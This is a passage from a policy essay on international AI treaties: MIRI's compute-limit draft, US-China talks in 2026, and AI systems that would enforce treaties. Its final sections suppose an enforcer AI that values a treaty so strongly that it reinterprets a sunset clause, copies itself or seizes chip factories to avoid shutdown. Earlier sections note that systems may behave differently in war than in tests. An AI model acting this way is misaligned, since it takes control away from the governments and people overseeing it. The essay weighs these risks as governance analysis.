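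- **An executive council.** The United States and China govern the agreement at first, and may admit other powerful states.

People could keep using existing models, but the limit on new ones is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times the permitted amount of computing, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took roughly five times. The FRONTIER Act, the US bill discussed in the previous section, applies only above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's limit.

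The rule about chips is meant to make secret training too slow to be worthwhile. If each H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

Better algorithms would undermine this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹, below even the monitoring threshold, and the 16 chips could train it in about six days. A single breakthrough could have a similar effect with less warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, although its proponents say they are not excited about doing so.

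To verify the agreement, intelligence agencies and police would look for chips using sales records, electricity consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then get physical access to the chips to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Voluntary declarations wouldn't be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Verifying the research ban would depend more on people. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations.

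The agreement would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for lifting it include several years' record of solving alignment problems and a safe international project to continue the work. The coalition's enforcement also covers states outside the agreement, so withdrawing would be unlike withdrawing from the ABM Treaty. A country that left and began working towards superintelligence could face export controls and sanctions, and then other measures to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work.

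Enforcing a treaty could work against a small country, but it is hard to see who would enforce it against its two leading members, the United States and China. If the United States left, China could threaten to resume its own research or to go to war. The threat to resume research might deter a president who feared an uncontrolled race, but not one who expected the United States to win it.

### Objections to the draft

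Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't currently have the will to sign such an agreement. They propose reaching it in stages, beginning with confidence-building measures, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade leaders. Much therefore depends on whether leaders believe the risk is that high. Someone who puts it at one in a thousand, or who thinks careful developers could use AI to solve the alignment problem during a short pause, has much less reason to accept a halt lasting decades. People would also go without cures and other benefits during the halt.

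Another objection is that the agreement would help authoritarian governments, since it would require them to track researchers and bring computing under central control. The draft's defenders reply that the current course is worse, because if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. The reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is far away, citizens would live with the surveillance for decades to avoid a danger that might never have arrived.

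The draft may also be too permissive. Because it leaves chips in place, a state could break out quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give other states a decade or more to respond, but people would lose the AI services that run on those chips. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version as a compromise and admit that it may not be the best one.

The November 2025 draft could become obsolete because it mostly controls training, on the assumption that nobody has yet trained a model that is dangerous to run. If someone has, governments would also need to control how people use the model, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. By August 2026, OpenAI could no longer rule out that its model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking.

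### The diplomacy of 2026

Actual negotiations have been far more modest. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under their trade-consultation mechanism in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When President Xi visited Washington later that month, he and President Trump agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are very similar, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and China called it AI.

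The White House gave no date for opening the US-China channel for AI incidents. It also didn't specify which incidents would justify using it or what each government would have to reveal, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. California already requires such reports, but a state agency can't operate a channel with the Chinese government.

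Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

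An unwritten understanding has no exit terms because there is no treaty to withdraw from. It would also be hard to verify, since an officer who has two seconds to approve each target a machine proposes is "involved" in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine.

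On 21 September, on the margins of the UN General Assembly, 22 states adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. The UN didn't adopt it, though people sometimes call it a UN declaration. The signatories want mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and suggest considering an international oversight body. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, who led the effort with Norway's prime minister, would prefer a body like the IAEA, according to enikos.gr's *AI*. The declaration doesn't call for slower development.

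Neither the United States nor China joined the declaration on AI regulation that 22 countries adopted at the UN. France, Italy, Poland and Britain hadn't signed when it was adopted either, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Skupina 22 zemí přijala v OSN deklaraci o regulaci umělé inteligence*. The next day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

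In November a UN committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, and both the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Governments this divided over where to discuss AI are unlikely to let foreign inspectors into their data centres soon.

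The incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick message from Washington might prevent retaliation. But the channel wouldn't stop either government from building anything. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship currently allows.

### How the United States could reassure its rivals

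Without a treaty, a state that expects to pull ahead might still try to convince others that it won't threaten their survival. Patell and Guest suggest measures that the United States could take by itself. A later government could get around each of them:

| Measure | What the United States would do | How a later government could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Model specifications | Write respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave | Rewrite the document and retrain the model |
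| Hardware limits | Use chips that stop AI systems from acquiring certain dangerous capabilities | Obtain chips without the limits |
| Institutional checks | Appoint cautious officials and give Congress more say over the use of force | Replace the officials, or reinterpret the law |
| Escrow | Keep valuable assets where another party could seize them | Take the assets back by force |

A model specification sets out the behaviour developers should train for, but training sometimes fails to produce it. Rivals could learn something about the government's intentions even from a rule it could easily remove, and they would learn more if changing the rule required a public process. The hardware limits are further off because the chips may take several years to develop.

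The institutional checks need no new technology, but American presidents have often found ways around the checks that already exist. The Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities", so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit didn't apply. The Trump administration said it didn't need Congress's approval to bomb Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress before a significant conflict, defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by AI-controlled weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

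Patell and Guest therefore suggest that Congress write any new law with such attacks in mind. It could also insist on hearing about secret weapons programmes that use AI, some of which the Pentagon can currently disclose to only a handful of members. But by creating special rules for AI-derived weapons, these reforms could convince rivals that such weapons are almost ready.

Escrow means leaving something valuable with a third party, which returns it only if the depositor keeps its promise. If the third party returns the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait until then and attack the next day. The United States could avoid this problem by keeping many of its AI chips permanently in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. American forces might try to capture the chips first, but they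 would have to strike both the host and its rival at once. Chips age quickly, so the United States would have to keep sending new ones or the deposit would lose its value.

A rival is hardest to reassure when it is sure that the United States will gain overwhelming power and suspects that the United States would want to use that power. This is the most severe form of the power-shift problem, because the United States would gain enormously from breaking its promise and might have nobody left to fear.

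The United States can reassure a rival more easily when the rival is unsure whether anyone will gain overwhelming power, or who will. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the rival would rather go to war than accept more than a 5% chance of being overpowered. If it is certain that the United States will gain such power, the United States has to convince it that the chance of aggression is no higher than 5%. If it instead sees an even chance that such power is possible, and an even chance that the United States would be the one to get it, it will tolerate a 20% chance that the United States would then use it aggressively, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. A rival that expects to catch up eventually also needs the promise to last only until then. Patell and Guest consider these conditions more realistic than certainty, and they are a reason to start making commitments before the winner is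 known.

### What both sides would have to verify

MacAskill's essay for Forethought suggests that two states could use AGI to bind themselves to a treaty, much as a single power could use it to entrench a constitution. Every military and police AI or robot in both countries would have to be aligned with the treaty, so that none would obey an order to break it. He thinks both sides would probably want some such treaties, though not necessarily permanent ones, to avoid the waste of war or economic conflict.

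AI systems that enforce treaties would have refused to build the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which violated the ABM Treaty. But they would have let George W. Bush withdraw the United States from that treaty, because he followed its exit clause. They would also have had to decide whether North Korea owed only one more day's notice before leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI enforcer can't keep a state in a treaty whose terms allow it to leave, so negotiators would have to settle the exit terms much more carefully than usual.

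Before relying on such a treaty, each side would have to verify several things about the other:

- **Its known systems really follow the treaty.** Good behaviour in tests isn't enough, because a system might behave differently in a war. MacAskill expects that researchers may eventually be able to read an AI's goals from its weights, but they can't yet do this reliably.
- **Nobody has altered the systems since the inspection.** Someone with access to a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests.
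- **It has no secret systems.** Inspectors would have to account for enough of the country's computing power to rule out a hidden data centre.
- **Its systems can't be tricked about the facts.** A government that wanted to attack could feed its own AI false evidence that the other side had struck first.

Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that would fire only in response to an attack. Each government would have a reason to propose conditions for firing that it secretly knew how to fake. Simpler rules would be easier to agree on, such as requiring a missile to disable itself when it enters a rival's airspace. The missile would only need to detect its location, not determine who started the war, as it would under a rule against firing first.

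Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. Many have electronic locks that prevent anyone from firing them without authorisation. But these locks guard against rogue officers, while a treaty lock would have to stop the government itself, which owns the weapon and employs the engineers who maintain it.

### Each new model would have to inherit the treaty

Even if both sides passed every check, the treaty could fail when their AI systems are next upgraded, because a system that would never break the treaty might unknowingly help build a successor that would.

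Patell and Guest consider a safeguard in which each AI system refuses to help build a successor that lacks the same guarantee. This safeguard has to work at every transfer from one generation of systems to the next. If 99% of transfers succeed, the chance that the guarantee survives 50 of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If AI research sped up enough to produce a new generation every month, 50 generations would take about four years.

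If inspections between generations caught nine out of ten failures in time to repair them, the chance of surviving 50 transfers would rise to about 95%. But inspectors would have to examine every new model in both countries thoroughly before it entered service, and a government that feared falling behind would want to shorten the inspections.

A state could also avoid the guarantee by having human engineers build a system without its AI's help, starting from an old model that never had the guarantee or a foreign one with public weights. One proposed deterrent is a mechanism that would lock or destroy a state's existing AI systems if the state were caught building unrestricted ones. The mechanism would need very good evidence, since a rival could otherwise disarm the state by faking a violation.

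### How the same technique could make bad rules permanent

If the guarantee survived every upgrade, nobody could correct a mistake in the treaty, which is why Patell and Guest warn that the technique could lock in bad principles.

The rules could look harmless when governments agreed on them. For example, two governments might fix each country's share of the world's computing power at its level on the day they signed. This could prevent a dangerous race, but fifty years later it might leave a much more populous country with almost no computing power, even though that country had never signed.

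Governments might also use such treaties against their own people. At Troppau in 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed to put down revolutions in other European states, by force if necessary. Austrian troops crushed one in Naples the following year. But the three powers' interests soon diverged, and by the end of the decade Russia had fought a war against the Ottoman Empire that helped Greek rebels win independence. If AI-controlled armies had enforced the agreement, it might have remained in force even after the three rulers fell out and their dynasties ended.

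### Would an expiry date help?

With a sunset clause, people who found a rule harmful would have to live with it only until the treaty came up for renewal. In the Troppau example, rulers would have had to agree again every few years to keep suppressing revolutions, and one of them would probably have refused eventually.

Expiry dates would end good treaties as well as bad ones. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed only one extension, so its legal limits ended in February 2026 whether or not the nuclear danger had passed.

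Suppose a useful treaty has a 10% chance of lapsing at each renewal because of a quarrel or an election. If it comes up for renewal every five years, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving the ten renewals needed to last beyond 50 years. With a 25-year term, it needs only two renewals and has an 81% chance. But people who found a serious mistake just after a renewal would have to live with it for almost 25 years instead of almost five. A short term is therefore better for rules that are more likely to be mistaken, and a long term is better for rules whose lapse would allow something irreversible.

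If two states expect an AI treaty to lapse in a year, each will want to be ready to race as soon as it does, and its preparations will alarm the other. Renewing the treaty several years before it expires would give them time to negotiate, but by then one side may have grown much stronger and demand better terms.

States can also give up a sunset clause. The NPT originally required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. This made the treaty more stable but deprived states without nuclear weapons of some bargaining power, since they could no longer threaten to let the treaty end if the nuclear powers failed to disarm.

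Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a member complained of serious violations, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest cite this "snapback" as a precedent for automatic penalties. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, shortly before their right to do so expired, and the sanctions formally returned in September. Russia and China called the move invalid. The sanctions could return without a vote in favour, but states still had to decide for themselves whether to enforce them.

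### Who may revise the treaty?

A revision procedure could let states correct mistakes without putting the whole treaty at risk. The main difficulty is deciding who takes part. The MIRI draft lets a very small council change the rules so that it can respond quickly, but two governments could then agree on a change that suited them and harmed everyone else. The Antarctic protocol has the opposite problem, since any one of the 26 original voting states can block a change to the mining ban by refusing to ratify it.

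Negotiators could combine the two approaches. A small council could tighten limits in an emergency, while relaxing them would need wide agreement and a long delay. This makes sense for a ban on training superintelligence, where a mistaken relaxation might be impossible to reverse. It suits surveillance powers less well because tightening the rules could itself be irreversible, so the long delay should apply to any expansion of those powers.

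An AI enforcer would also have to determine whose instructions count. If a general overthrew an elected government and asked to end the treaty, while the exiled president asked to keep it, human diplomats could stall or deal with both. An enforcer that controlled the army would have to obey one of them, and its choice could decide who governs the country. Negotiators could write rules for recognising governments, but they can't foresee every coup, disputed election or secession.

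### Who could stop the enforcer?

An AI system that enforced a treaty would also have to interpret any sunset clause in it. If training had made the system value the treaty too strongly, it might find reasons why the clause didn't apply, for instance that a minor violation had paused the countdown to expiry. North Korea also interpreted its notice period in its own favor, but it was one government facing many others, whereas nobody could overrule a system that controlled the armies and police of every party to the treaty.

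One safeguard is to run the enforcer on hardware that stops working on a set date unless both governments renew it, as in the proposal for flexible hardware described in the first section. Stopping the enforcer then wouldn't require its agreement. But the hardware would protect people only if the enforcer couldn't copy itself elsewhere or take control of chip factories. Both sides' systems would also have to stop at the same time, because a country whose AI-run army shut down first would be defenceless.

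Governments could instead limit what the enforcer controls. It might inspect data centres and report violations while people kept command of the armed forces. It then couldn't impose an expired treaty on anyone, but a government could ignore its reports, as North Korea ignored the inspectors.

This conflict is hard to avoid, because anyone who can switch off the enforcer can also release a state from its promise. A reasonable compromise would be to require both governments to agree before switching it off. Neither could then leave alone, but together they could still end a treaty that had turned out badly for both. However, the people a treaty harms may have no say in that decision. If two governments had agreed to protect each other from revolution, as the rulers at Troppau did for their fellow monarchs, neither would have any reason to switch the enforcer off.
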